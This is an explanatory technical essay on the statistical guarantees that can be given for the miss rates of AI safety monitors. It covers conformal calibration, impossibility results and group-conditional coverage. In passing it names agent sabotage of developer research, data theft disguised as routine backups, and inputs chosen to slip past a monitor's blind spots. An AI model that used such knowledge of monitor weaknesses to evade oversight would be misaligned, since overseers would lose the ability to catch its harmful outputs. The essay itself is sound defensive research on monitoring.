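Companies with few dangerous examples may want to use all of them for both training and calibration. Some methods for prediction intervals do this by retraining the model many times. Full conformal prediction retrains it with each possible answer for the new case added to the data, while jackknife+ retrains it once for each example, leaving that example out. Both have a marginal guarantee, but Bian and Barber prove that neither has a useful calibration-conditional one without further assumptions. For each method, there is a training algorithm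 that, on close to a fraction e of training sets, produces intervals that miss almost every new case.

This theorem describes what can happen as n grows, and it is weak at the low targets that monitors need. Its lower bound on the chance of such a disaster is e − 6√(ln n / n). At a 1% target, the bound is negative until n reaches about 5.6 million, so for smaller datasets the theorem doesn't show that a disaster is possible.

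Bian and Barber do find a confidence bound for a related method, CV+, which splits the n examples into K folds of m each and retrains the model K times. With probability at least 1 − d, its error rate is at most

2e + √(2 ln(K/d) / m).

With 10,000 examples in ten folds, a 1% target and 95% confidence, that comes to 12.3%. A company could get a limit of 1% by setting aside 299 of those examples for calibration and training on the other 9,701. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) also gives bounds for full conformal prediction and jackknife+, assuming that changing one training example changes the trained model very little. The paper works through ridge regression, a simple linear method, so a company would have to show that its own monitor is stable in this sense before using these bounds.

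### The 59-run rule in nuclear licensing

Nuclear engineers use the k = 1 formula to show that a reactor would survive a loss of coolant. In such an accident the fuel overheats, and the metal cladding around it must not get hotter than 1200 °C. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) gives the criterion as a probability of at least 95%, at a confidence level of at least 95%, that the peak temperature stays within this limit. Engineers call this "95/95".

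Older licensing calculations used prescribed pessimistic assumptions. In 1988 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, approved a rule change that let operators use a best-estimate model with a statistical allowance for its uncertainty. To calculate the allowance, engineers give each uncertain input of an accident simulation a probability distribution. They draw 59 sets of inputs at random, run the simulation on each set, and take the highest of the 59 peak temperatures. The chance that all 59 runs come from the lower 95% of the simulation's temperature distribution is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the highest temperature they saw is above the 95th percentile. If that highest temperature is below 1200 °C, the reactor meets the criterion.

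Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, describe the 59-run formula as common in the industry and warn that it tends to overestimate the 95th percentile substantially. In their test on a standard bell curve, where the true 95th percentile is 1.645, the formula gave 2.313, which is 41% too high. Similarly, a monitor calibrated on the minimum number of examples tends to have a lower threshold than necessary, so it raises more false alarms.

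More runs reduce the overshoot. With 93 runs, for example, engineers can use the second-highest temperature instead of the highest. *Rank statistics and bootstrap* notes that engineers adopted the method in the 1990s, when they could not afford many simulations, and proposes several hundred runs now that computing is cheaper. A company that wants more dangerous transcripts can get them by buying computing time only if it is willing to calibrate on synthetic ones.

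The 95/95 result describes what the simulation would produce if the engineers ran it indefinitely with inputs from the distributions they chose. Because a computer draws the inputs, the runs are independent and their inputs come from those distributions. The 59 runs can't show whether the simulation describes a real reactor. The 95% is also conditional on an accident of the specified kind having begun, much as a miss rate is conditional on an output being dangerous. In Germany, according to Kloos and Pointner, the criterion is met if a "penalized" hot fuel rod, meaning one modelled under unfavourable assumptions, stays within the limit with the required probability. So some of the safety margin comes from the choice of what to simulate, and the statistics don't measure that part.

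A monitor's calibration set is weaker evidence than the 59 runs, because the company can't draw it at random from the attacks that customers will face next year.

### How the gap closes with more data

Confidence costs a company a lower threshold, and the cost shrinks as the calibration set grows. At a target of 1%, the two guarantees lead to these thresholds:

| Dangerous examples | Rank for an average of 1% | Limit on t at that rank, 95% confidence | Rank for t ≤ 1%, 95% confidence | Average miss rate at that rank |
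|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 3.0% | none | n/a |
| 299 | 3 | 2.1% | 1 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.6% | 5 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.2% | 84 | 0.84% |

With 1,000 examples, to be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 1%, the company has to move the threshold from the tenth-lowest score to the fifth-lowest, which halves its average miss rate. With 10,000, it only has to move from the 100th-lowest score to the 84th-lowest. The standard deviation of t is then about 0.1 percentage points, so a company that aims for an average of exactly 1% will get a true miss rate between 0.8% and 1.2% about 95% of the time. For most purposes, it no longer matters which of the two guarantees the company meant, provided that its examples are independent and come from the right source.

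With less data, a customer needs to know which guarantee a figure refers to, because neither implies the other at the same e. A marginal guarantee of 1% allows a large minority of monitors to miss more than 1%. A guarantee of "at most 1% with 95% confidence" does not limit the miss rate in the remaining 5% of calibrations. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* shows that the average miss rate can then be as high as e + d − ed, which is 5.95% here, if the monitors from those calibrations miss everything. A customer who also knows that the company used the rank rule on 299 independent examples can replace 5.95% with 0.33%, so n and k are worth publishing along with the limit.

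In Vovk's spam experiment, with 999 calibration messages and a 5% target, the error rate on 1,000 test messages ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% over eight runs. Part of this spread comes from random variation in the test sets, which are about the same size as the calibration sets. Vovk also reports that other random splits usually gave fewer errors than the worst of these eight.

Vovk also divided the test messages by how many dollar signs they contained. The error rate averaged 2.86% on messages with many and 6.70% on the rest. With a million calibration messages, the overall rate would have been almost exactly 5%, but the classifier would still have had a higher error rate on messages with few dollar signs.

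## Theory: why no useful guarantee covers every input

The marginal and calibration-conditional guarantees average over dangerous inputs, while an input-conditional guarantee applies to each one. Statisticians have proved that a monitor can have an input-conditional guarantee for every possible distribution only if it flags nearly everything.

### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a company promises that its monitor has at most a chance e of missing any particular dangerous input, whatever distribution the company's data come from. As before, this chance is over the random draw of the company's n labelled examples.

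Proposition 4 of Vovk's paper on the eight notions of validity shows what this guarantee implies for classifiers that output a set of possible labels. Suppose that, for every distribution, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − e at almost every input. Then at almost every new input, meaning one that has zero probability of turning up again exactly, the set contains each label with probability at least 1 − e, whether that label is right or wrong. A monitor that has this guarantee and flags an input when its set includes "dangerous" must therefore flag almost every new input with probability at least 1 − e, even if the input is harmless.

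A company can't avoid this limit by making the promise only for dangerous inputs. Vovk's proof assigns the same label to every input in a small region and uses the promise only there. If that label is "dangerous", the proof requires only a promise about dangerous inputs.

With e = 1%, the monitor's false-alarm rate on new outputs must average at least 99% over calibration sets, so on average at most 1% of harmless outputs go unflagged. By Markov's inequality, at most 2% of calibrations can leave half or more of harmless outputs unflagged.

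Vovk adapted the proposition from a lemma about numerical predictions that Lei and Wasserman proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). The lemma uses an interval meant to contain the true number instead of a classifier's set of labels. For the guarantee to hold at every input, the interval has to be infinitely long.

The figure of 1 − e can't be raised, because a trivial monitor attains it. This monitor flags each input with probability 99%, regardless of its content, so it misses each dangerous input with probability 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that any procedure with the guarantee is as uninformative as this one.

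### A proof for text

The theorem does not strictly apply to text. An output is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet, so every output that can occur has some positive probability of occurring again. But the idea of the proof still works for text, and it becomes simpler.

Suppose a harmless output, such as one particular recipe for lentil soup, makes up a share p of the traffic. A second world could be identical to ours except that this exact recipe is labeled "dangerous". The promise covers every distribution, so in the second world the monitor must flag the recipe with probability at least 1 − e.

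The company learns which world it is in only from its n labelled examples. These look the same in both worlds unless the recipe is among them, which has probability at most np, because each of the n draws has probability p of producing it. If the examples look the same, the procedure produces the same monitor. The probability of flagging the recipe can therefore differ between the two worlds by at most np, so in our world it is at least

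1 − e − np.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the version for continuous inputs in much the same way. They mix a tiny weight of one chosen example into the distribution, which leaves an error term of n times that weight, and shrink the weight to zero. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) changes the labels at a single input, as above, and derives the result from the classical theory of statistical tests. With text we can't shrink p to zero, but it's already tiny for a novel output. If a language model gives each word of a 200-word output a probability of one half, the whole output has probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. With a million labelled examples, np is then about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. For np to reach 1% with that many examples, the exact output would have to make up one in 100 million outputs, which is plausible only for short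 stock replies.

A better scoring model doesn't help. It may score the soup recipe correctly in our world, but the promise also covers the second world, where that score is wrong, and the company has no data that would tell the two apart. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) gives the same intuition for continuous inputs, where the old inputs almost surely all differ from the new one and so carry no information about its label.

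Averaged over harmless traffic, the bound becomes 1 − e − r, where r is the chance that a harmless output exactly repeats one of the labelled examples. If 5% of harmless outputs are stock phrases that the company has already labelled, the false-alarm rate must still average at least 94%. A company could get close to that rate by keeping a list of known harmless outputs and flagging everything else. This monitor never misses a harmful output, as long as the same output always gets the same label.

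When inputs do repeat, the promise is achievable. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for inputs that take only a few distinct values, with a method that sets a separate threshold for each value. The amount of repetition needed is clearer for a related task, giving each input a confidence interval for its average label. For a monitor, that average would be the probability that a labeller calls the output dangerous. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) proves a lower bound on the length of any such interval that is valid for every distribution. If inputs never repeat, the bound doesn't shrink however many examples the company collects.

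*Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) covers the cases in between. With n examples and M distinct inputs, the intervals can shrink towards zero when M is far below n², but not when it is far above. The square arises because the method uses pairs of examples that share an input, and n examples form about n²/2 pairs. With 10,000 examples, n² is 100 million, while a vocabulary of 1,000 words already allows a billion three-word outputs.

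The marginal guarantee still holds when the recipe is counted as dangerous, because the recipe is so rare. Counting it adds only a share p of the traffic to the dangerous outputs, so a monitor that misses it every time has almost the same average miss rate as before.

### Every group above a given size

A customer might accept a weaker guarantee, under which the monitor could miss a single unusual output but not a sizeable group of dangerous ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of guarantee in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. The error rate must be at most e within every group of inputs that makes up at least a share g of the data, and the groups don't have to be specified in advance.

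An easy way to meet the demand is to make the overall error rate at most e × g. Even if every error fell within one group of share g, the error rate in that group would be at most eg/g = e. With e = 1% and g = 1%, the overall rate has to be at most 0.01%. Barber and colleagues call this solution naive because it meets the demand only by being more cautious everywhere.

Their main theorem shows that no method does substantially better. It concerns intervals for numerical predictions. Let L(t) be the shortest average length of any interval that misses at most a share t of cases overall, where the designer of the interval is allowed to know the true distribution. If a method meets the demand for every distribution, then on any distribution whose inputs never repeat exactly, its average length is at least the lowest value, over all c between 0 and 1, of

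(1 − e)/(1 − ce) × L(ceg).

The c allows for methods that use up some of their permitted errors by sometimes outputting nothing, as the coin-flipping monitor does. This doesn't reduce the average length by much. The fraction is never below 1 − e, and L(ceg) is never below L(eg), so the average length is at least (1 − e) × L(eg). At e = g = 1%, a method that meets the demand needs intervals that are, on average, at least 99% as long as the shortest ones that are right 99.99% of the time.

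The same result holds for a fixed monitor with a threshold, whatever the distribution of scores. The lowest-scoring 1% of dangerous outputs form a group of share g, and they include the outputs that the monitor misses first. If the monitor misses at most 1% of this group, it catches everything that scores higher, so it misses at most 1% of 1% of all dangerous outputs. The requirement is therefore equivalent to an overall miss rate of at most 0.01%.

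Missing so little can cause many more false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example of a fairly good monitor, that the scores of harmless and dangerous outputs follow two bell curves of the same width, with centres five standard deviations apart. At a miss rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate is 0.37%. At 0.01% it is 10%, about 27 times as high. For the lower miss rate, the company also needs at least 9,999 dangerous examples instead of 99 to guarantee the average miss rate, and at least 29,956 instead of 299 to guarantee the rate with 95% confidence.

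In this calculation, g is a share of the dangerous outputs. A monitor that flags nothing can meet a similar promise about shares of all traffic. If one output in 10,000 is dangerous, that monitor misses 0.01% of all traffic, so missed outputs are at most 1% of any group that makes up at least 1% of the traffic. Barber and colleagues prove that a bound for all groups of inputs extends to groups chosen by their true label, such as "dangerous shell scripts". But the group must still make up at least a share g of all the data, and dangerous outputs may be much rarer than that.

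The demand is easier to meet if it covers fewer groups. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a family of groups by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can divide up in every possible way. If the VC dimension is far below gn/(log n)², their adapted method gives intervals close to the best of their kind. If the family can divide up almost every set of 2n + 2 points in every way, and the promise has to hold for all exchangeable data, restricting the groups doesn't make the demand any easier to meet.

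A simple-sounding family can be rich in this sense. The family of half-spaces, which are the regions on one side of a flat boundary, reaches the limit when the inputs have 2n + 1 dimensions, where n is the number of examples. If a company describes each output by 8,192 numbers, the family reaches this limit with up to 4,095 examples.

The problem is worse for linear probes. These monitors score an output by a weighted sum of numbers from inside the language model, and flag it if the sum is high enough. The outputs that such a probe scores lowest form a half-space, so a promise that covers all half-spaces requires an overall miss rate of e × g, however many examples the company has. This requirement does not apply to groups that the company names in advance, without reference to the monitor's scores, because it can collect examples of each.

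### Giving up "every distribution"

One objection is that a monitor shouldn't have to allow for the second world, because no labeller would call one soup recipe dangerous and every other soup recipe harmless.

The monitor has to allow for absurd distributions because the guarantee covers every distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the resulting false alarms can't be confined to those distributions, because the conclusion holds for every distribution whose inputs never repeat, however well behaved. The monitor raises false alarms under ordinary distributions because it can't distinguish them from absurd ones.

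The objection does show that a company could instead exclude the absurd worlds explicitly. It would then promise "at most a chance e of a miss on each dangerous input, provided that the data have such-and-such a structure". The theorems are consistent with such a promise, but it is useful only if the data really have that structure.

Some definitions of "dangerous" allow a guarantee that covers every input. Suppose "dangerous" means that an output contains a certain secret access key, character for character. A text search catches every such output, and anyone can confirm this by reading the code, without calibration data. However, this definition excludes an output with the key spelled backwards, which would be just as useful to a thief. For a definition such as "gives real help to someone building a weapon", no program is correct by construction, because if one existed, the company would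 use it as the monitor.

Another option is to assume a formula. Tibshirani and colleagues show that the textbook prediction interval for linear regression has exactly the right coverage at every input, even in small samples. This result requires the quantity of interest to be a weighted sum of known features plus bell-curve noise with the same spread at every input. For a monitor, that might mean assuming that a labeller's danger rating is a weighted sum of measured features, plus noise that is as large for poems as for shell scripts. Few people, if any, would accept that assumption for harm in general.

 

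A company could test the formula on its data, but a wrong formula can still pass a test of the overall error rate. For example, Lei and Wasserman fitted the textbook model to data on about 400 cars to predict fuel consumption from horsepower, and drew a 90% band around the predictions. Overall coverage was reasonably close to 90%, but the band was too wide for cars with little power and too narrow for powerful ones, because the noise varied with horsepower.

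### Smoothness

A weaker and more believable assumption is that similar outputs are about equally dangerous. If hundreds of soup recipes are harmless, the next one probably is too. Lei and Wasserman state a precise assumption of this type for numerical predictions. Inputs are points in a d-dimensional cube, and when an input moves a little, the distribution of its label changes by at most a constant L times the distance. They also assume that the density of inputs stays above some positive number throughout the cube, and they add some more technical conditions.

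To use this for a monitor, a company needs a measure of distance under which nearby outputs are about equally dangerous. Counting changed characters won't work, because a command that deletes one folder may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes the whole disk. Distance between a language model's internal representations is more promising, since those two commands may be far apart by that measure. But the assumption that nearby outputs are about equally dangerous has to hold for every pair of outputs, and an attacker will look for the pairs where it fails.

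The company can refute the assumption by finding two outputs that are close together and have different labels. It can't confirm the assumption from labelled examples, for the same reason it can't keep the original promise. Suppose a statistical test on n labelled examples passes smooth data 95% of the time. If we change the label of one output that has probability p, the data are no longer smooth at that point, but the test still passes at least 95% − np of the time.

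The condition on the density is harder to accept. For a monitor, it means that no region of possible outputs is empty, so with enough data the company will have examples similar to any output the monitor might receive. A company can check this for a particular region by counting its examples there. An attacker who invents a new style of attack is choosing a region where the company has no examples.

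### Large samples

Under these assumptions, Lei and Wasserman's method satisfies the input-conditional guarantee in the limit as n grows. It divides the cube into small cells and calibrates separately in each one. The guarantee for a cell as a whole doesn't require smoothness, which is needed only to extend the guarantee to the individual points inside. Vovk also notes that the impossibility theorem doesn't rule out guarantees that hold in the limit.

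This works well with a single input variable and a modest sample size. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, ten cells and a coverage target of 90%, Lei and Wasserman's band had the target coverage at all input values. A band calibrated only for the overall average covered too much at low values and too little at high ones.

With many features, there are too many cells to fill with data. If a company describes each output by 20 features and cuts each feature's range in half, it gets 2²⁰ cells, or about a million. Each cell is still large, since it spans half the range of every feature. To guarantee an average miss rate of 1% in each cell without flagging everything there, the company needs 99 dangerous examples per cell, or more than 100 million in total.

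Lei and Wasserman calculate how fast the error shrinks, where the error is the size of the difference between their prediction set and the ideal one. In a typical case it is proportional to

(log n / n)^(1/(d + 3)).

Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 16 times as much data when d = 1, about 8,000 times when d = 10, and about 10³¹ times when d = 100. The paper also proves that no other method has a faster rate under the same assumptions, and says its bands are unsuitable for problems with many dimensions.

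The rate is much better if danger depends on only three or four underlying features, rather than on thousands, and the company knows which ones. That may be true of some narrow kinds of harm, but it is one more assumption about outputs that nobody has seen yet. Even then, a guarantee in the limit doesn't give a miss rate for the n that the company has. To calculate one, the company would need to know constants such as L. The argument about the 95% test applies to these too, because a single unseen output can make the true L much larger than the data suggest.

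Lee and Ren's approach does not require smoothness. It controls how much the error rate varies across a large family of neighbourhoods, which the user chooses in advance, but gives no guarantee for individual inputs. Their main version limits the root mean square of the error rates, which gives extra weight to the worst neighbourhoods. If the root mean square is at most 1%, then at most one neighbourhood in 100 can have an error rate of 10% or more, though the bound does not identify which ones. A plain average of 1% would allow up to one in ten.

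## Theory: guarantees for named groups of inputs

A company can make promises about kinds of input that it names in advance, even though no useful guarantee covers every dangerous input. A group-conditional guarantee bounds the miss rate within each named group, such as a type of hazard, a language or a tool that an agent can call.

A low overall miss rate can hide a high miss rate for one group of inputs. Suppose 2% of dangerous items are in one language, and a monitor misses half of these and catches everything else. Its overall miss rate is 1%. If 40% of a customer's dangerous items are in that language, the same monitor misses 20% of that customer's dangerous items. Vovk gives a similar example in which a predictor errs for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both men and women could object to calling its error rate 5%.

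### Separate calibration

The simplest remedy is to sort the dangerous calibration examples by group and apply the rank rule to each group separately. Vovk's Proposition 3 shows that, if the examples are exchangeable, the chance of an error given the new example's category is then at most e, because the rank argument applies within each group. Each group can also have its own target, so a company could set a miss rate of 5% for spam and 0.1% for weapons.

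Proposition 3 is a marginal guarantee within each group. To get a limit with stated confidence, the company applies the binomial bound to each group and divides the allowed chance of failure, d, among the groups, as it would among candidate monitors. For a 1% limit in each of 20 groups, with 95% confidence in all 20, the minimum is 597 examples, as it is for 20 candidates, but each group needs its own 597.

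| Promise, with a 1% target in each of 20 groups | Examples per group | Examples in all | Chance that at least one group's true miss rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over calibration sets | 99 | 1,980 | 99.99% |
| 95% confidence for each group alone | 299 | 5,980 | 64% |
| 95% confidence for all 20 at once | 597 | 11,940 | 4.8% |

The last column assumes independent examples, no tied scores, and a threshold set at the lowest score in each group. In the first row, about seven of the 20 groups will typically have a true miss rate above 1%, even though the guarantee about averages holds for all 20.

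When the groups share no examples, their sampling errors are independent, and an exact calculation lowers the number needed per group from 597 to 594. The allowed 5% can also be divided unequally. A company with only 459 examples of one group can give that group one percentage point of the 5%, and it then needs 614 examples of each of the others. With equal division, a company needs 818 examples per group if it sets each threshold at the second-lowest score, so that a single mislabelled transcript can't determine it.

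If the company collects dangerous examples at random and the rarest group makes up 2% of them, it needs about 30,000 to get 597 from that group. It can avoid most of this work by searching for examples of each group, because a group's bound depends only on how the company drew the examples within that group. For the same reason, the bounds still hold if the proportions of the groups change. If the groups cover all dangerous items and each has a miss rate of at most 1%, any mixture of them also has a miss rate of at most 1%.

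Dividing inputs into finer groups leaves fewer labelled examples in each. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) points out that existing methods for calibrating each class separately work poorly when each class has few labelled examples. Merging two groups increases the sample size, but the guarantee then covers only their average. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem and Pontes, 2026) instead bounds the error at every level of a hierarchy, which for a monitor might run from "cyberattacks" down to "ransomware". It also divides the allowed chance of failure among the groups. The theory requires this division, though it made almost no difference in the paper's test with five groups.

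### When the group is unknown

A monitor can usually identify which language an output is in or which tool it calls. Identifying the type of hazard is harder, because recognising that an output helps with a cyberattack is the task the monitor was built for.

To keep the promise for every type of hazard, the monitor then has to flag any output that would be flagged under at least one type's threshold. If it uses the same score for all types, it has to apply the lowest of the 20 thresholds to every output. This threshold is the lowest of all 11,940 calibration scores. If the types are equally common, the average miss rate is at most 0.008%, far below the 1% the company wanted to promise.

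The extra caution causes false alarms. In the earlier example of two bell curves five standard deviations apart, if every type of hazard follows the same curve, a monitor given the type would have a false-alarm rate of about 2%, while one that has to use the lowest threshold would have about 11%. A separate scoring function for each type may help, but the false alarms from 20 scoring functions also add up.

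### Overlapping groups

When an agent writes an email in French and sends it through a browser for a bank, the email belongs to three groups, defined by language, tool and kind of customer. Ten languages, eight tools and five kinds of customer make 400 combinations. Calibrating each combination separately, with 95% confidence in all 400 at once, takes 895 examples per combination, or 358,000 in total.

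Barber and colleagues keep the 23 original groups and let them overlap. Their method finds a threshold for each group and gives every output the lowest, most cautious threshold among the groups it belongs to. Lowering a threshold never adds misses, so each group's limit still holds. With confidence divided among 23 groups, each group needs at least 611 examples. Each example counts towards three groups, so 6,110 examples can be enough if they are spread evenly. But the monitor is more cautious than necessary in most groups.

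*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) reduces this excess caution by fitting all the thresholds together. Applied to monitors, the method gives each group a number and sets an output's threshold to the sum of the numbers for its groups. It chooses the numbers that minimize a total penalty. Each missed example adds 1 − e to the penalty for every point its score is below the threshold, and each caught example adds e for every point its score is above it.

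Raising one group's number slightly increases the penalty at a rate of 1 − e for each missed example in the group and reduces it at a rate of e for each caught one. At the best fit these changes cancel, so the missed share of the group is e, apart from examples exactly at the threshold. This holds for every group at once, even if the groups overlap.

So far this describes only the old examples. To extend it to a new output, the monitor adds the output to the calibration set as if it were dangerous, refits all the numbers, and flags the output if its score reaches its threshold. If the new output really is dangerous, the fit treats it the same way as the old examples, so by symmetry its chance of being missed is at most e within each group.

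This guarantee holds for any finite list of groups and any sample size, but only on average over calibration sets. Gibbs and colleagues state that they have no version that holds with a stated confidence for a single calibration set, although the true error rates in their simulations stayed close to the target.

A guarantee that holds for any sample size can also be uninformative. If the calibration set has no dangerous examples from a group that doesn't overlap with any other, the basic method flags every input in that group. A randomized version achieves a miss rate of exactly e there, but only by flagging inputs at random, like the coin-flipping monitor from the impossibility theorem.

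Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proves a confidence bound for a simpler version, which fits the numbers once and leaves the new output out. With high probability, every group's miss rate is at most e plus a margin. The main term of the margin is proportional to

√(e / (share of the group × n)),

apart from a factor that depends on the number of groups and the logarithm of n. A group that is a hundredth as common therefore has ten times the margin. Duchi shows that this rate is the best possible, but the bound contains an unspecified constant, so a company can't calculate a limit from it.

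A cruder bound in the same paper has explicit constants. For 20 equal-sized groups, 11,940 examples and 95% confidence, it gives a margin of about 950 percentage points. Calibrating each group separately on the same examples gives a limit of 1%.

A company that wants both jointly fitted thresholds and a usable confidence limit can fit the thresholds on one set of examples and test the monitor on another. If the monitor catches all 597 fresh dangerous examples in each of 20 groups, the company can be 95% confident that all 20 miss rates are at most 1%.

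### Mixtures instead of groups

The main theorem of Gibbs and colleagues also covers properties that are a matter of degree, such as an output's length or the share of it that is computer code. The company lists some features, and the average miss rate is at most e under every reweighting of the dangerous outputs by a sum of multiples of those features, as long as no weight is negative. A group is the special case of a feature that is always 0 or 1. Again, the average includes the draw of the calibration set.

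They tested this by predicting crime rates in US communities, with 650 communities for calibration. The features were the shares of residents in four racial categories. Ordinary calibration met its 10% error target only overall. Their method also met it when they weighted the communities by each of the four shares.

Gibbs and colleagues also tested their method on data where the group of a new input is unknown. The data were microscope images of cells from a series of laboratory experiments, and the error rate of ordinary calibration varied widely between experiments. Because the name of the experiment would be unavailable for a new image, they trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from each one. When the method used these probabilities as features, the error rates were close to the target in all experiments. A company could similarly use estimated probabilities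 for each type of hazard. The theorem would then cover reweightings by these estimates, so a cyberattack that the classifier mistook for a chemistry question would count mostly as chemistry.

More features allow more guarantees, but when Gibbs and colleagues added features unrelated to the outcome, the prediction sets grew and the worst error rates moved further from the target. For a monitor, larger prediction sets mean more false alarms.

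*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) applies the approach to filters that remove false claims from a language model's answers, and also lets the guaranteed level vary. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% chance of an error-free answer required deleting almost all of the answer, so the method lowered the guarantee to 63% and kept nearly everything. A company could do the same with a monitor by fixing a tolerable false-alarm rate and publishing a higher miss rate for the groups where the monitor is weak.

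### Controlling the spread across neighbourhoods

Lee and Ren bound the root mean square of the miss rate over many neighbourhoods, using pairs of examples and without needing a short list of groups. If a monitor misses a share r of the dangerous outputs in a neighbourhood, it misses both of two drawn independently from them with probability r². Counting double misses in randomly chosen neighbourhoods therefore estimates the mean of r².

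The method needs a lot of data when the target miss rate is low. If each neighbourhood contains 5% of the dangerous outputs, only one pair in 400 falls entirely inside the neighbourhood drawn for it. At a 1% target, the formula then requires about four million pairs before the monitor can leave anything unflagged.

The mean is taken over calibration sets as well as neighbourhoods. In Lee and Ren's example, where the target is 10%, a randomly calibrated monitor has at most a 25% chance of a miss rate of 20% or more in a randomly chosen neighbourhood. The bad cases may be concentrated in a few unlucky calibrations, so a given company's monitor could have a miss rate this high in more than a quarter of neighbourhoods.

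### Flaw size in metal parts

Crack size makes conditional claims much easier for engineers who inspect metal parts. They prepare specimens with cracks of known sizes and record which ones the inspectors find. They then fit a curve for the probability of detection, typically with the log-odds of finding a crack rising linearly with the logarithm of its size. They use the curve to report a size, written a90/95, at which they are 95% confident that the inspection finds at least 90% of cracks.

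A simpler test uses 29 cracks of about the same size. Finding all 29 supports the claim of 90% detection with 95% confidence, because a method that detects 90% of such cracks would find all 29 only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹).

Statistically, this is separate calibration for a single group. If we also assume that larger cracks are easier to find, the result extends to every larger size without more specimens. The assumption has a physical basis, since a larger crack usually disturbs the inspector's ultrasound or electric current more. Size also determines how urgent a crack is, so engineers can assume that a crack of the reported size was missed, calculate how long it would take to become critical, and schedule the next inspection before then.

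Even so, the claimed rate is an average over cracks of a given size. An inspection that finds 90% of two-millimetre cracks may miss every one under a bolt head.

For dangerous AI outputs, labellers would have to be able to assess a comparable measure without using the monitor's score, and outputs that rank higher on it would have to be both easier to catch and more harmful. Explicitness doesn't reliably track harm. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators, includes the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. One of the language models tested let it through, which *Safety-Flag* attributes to the lack of any slur or profanity. More severe outputs probably aren't reliably easier to catch, because, unlike with cracks, a skilled attacker can make an output more harmful and better disguised at the same time.

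Some narrow dangers, such as data theft by an agent, come closer to allowing such a guarantee. A larger theft usually does more damage and is harder to hide in network traffic, and splitting it into small transfers doesn't change the total. A company could simulate 299 thefts of one size and, if its monitor caught all of them, claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate for that size is at most 1%. Extending the claim to larger thefts would require assuming that they are no harder to detect, which is false if the agent can pass off a large transfer as a routine backup.

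### Who picks the groups

Without a measure of size, a conditional claim depends on the list of groups, and the company that sells the monitor usually writes that list. Gibbs and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the field to choose the groups, and accept that others may reasonably disagree with the ones they chose.

The choice of groups can make a monitor look better than it is. A company that puts a badly covered language into a large "other languages" group can meet its 1% limit for every group on the list. The company can also do this by accident if it draws the group boundaries after seeing which examples the monitor missed. The theory requires the list to be fixed before calibration, although Gibbs and colleagues expect a few small adjustments afterwards to do little harm. A customer could reduce both problems by supplying the list.

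Sample sizes also influence which groups get onto the list. A company can fairly easily collect 597 phishing emails, but 597 independent cases of an agent sabotaging its developer's research are much harder to collect, so it would probably have to stage them or leave that group out.

Some dangers will belong to no named group. In Vovk's scheme every example has a category, so the leftovers form a group with their own threshold, and their bound averages over whatever kinds of leftovers the company collected. In the method of Gibbs and colleagues, the threshold is a sum with one term for each group that contains the output, so an output outside every group has a threshold of zero regardless of the data. The company can prevent this by adding a group that contains all outputs, as Barber and colleagues require. An unlisted danger is then covered only by the overall bound, which a monitor can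 meet while missing every instance of a danger that is rare enough.

*Safety-Flag* found that dedicated moderation models can miss more harmful content outside the categories their documentation covers. The problem is worse for a danger that first appears after calibration. No calibration example includes it, so a monitor could miss all of it and still meet the bound for every group, including the group of all outputs, as calculated on the data the company had.

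## Theory: carrying a guarantee into one deployment

Every bound so far assumes that the dangerous items in a deployment come from the same source as the calibration examples. As Gao points out, more calibration data can make it possible to set a threshold, but it can't guarantee that calibration and deployment match. The two may differ because customers vary, traffic changes over time, or someone picks inputs to get past the monitor. The company may not notice the mismatch, because a miss raises no alarm.

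### Customers as clusters

Suppose a company tests a monitor on 10,000 dangerous transcripts, 1,000 from each of ten randomly chosen customers, and the monitor catches them all. If the transcripts were independent draws from the traffic of all customers, the company could be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.03%. But suppose the monitor misses 10% of dangerous transcripts for a tenth of all customers, perhaps because their agents use an unusual tool, and misses none for the rest. The average miss rate over customers is 1%, and there is a 35% chance that the sample of ten includes none of the affected customers. In that case the company publishes a limit of 0.03%, while a tenth of its customers have a miss rate more than 300 times as high. Testing another 1,000 transcripts from each of the same ten customers would lower the limit further without revealing the problem.

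Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, explain the difficulty using the example of pupils sampled from classrooms. Pupils in one classroom tend to resemble each other, so a pupil from a new classroom is not exchangeable with the pupils in the sample. Lee et al. instead assume that the classrooms are exchangeable with one another, and that the pupils within each classroom are too.

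A company's options depend on whether it already has data from the customer. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) treats these cases as separate tasks. For an existing customer, the company can calibrate on that customer's examples alone, and the ordinary theory applies. Limiting the miss rate to 1% with 95% confidence then requires 299 independent dangerous examples from that customer.

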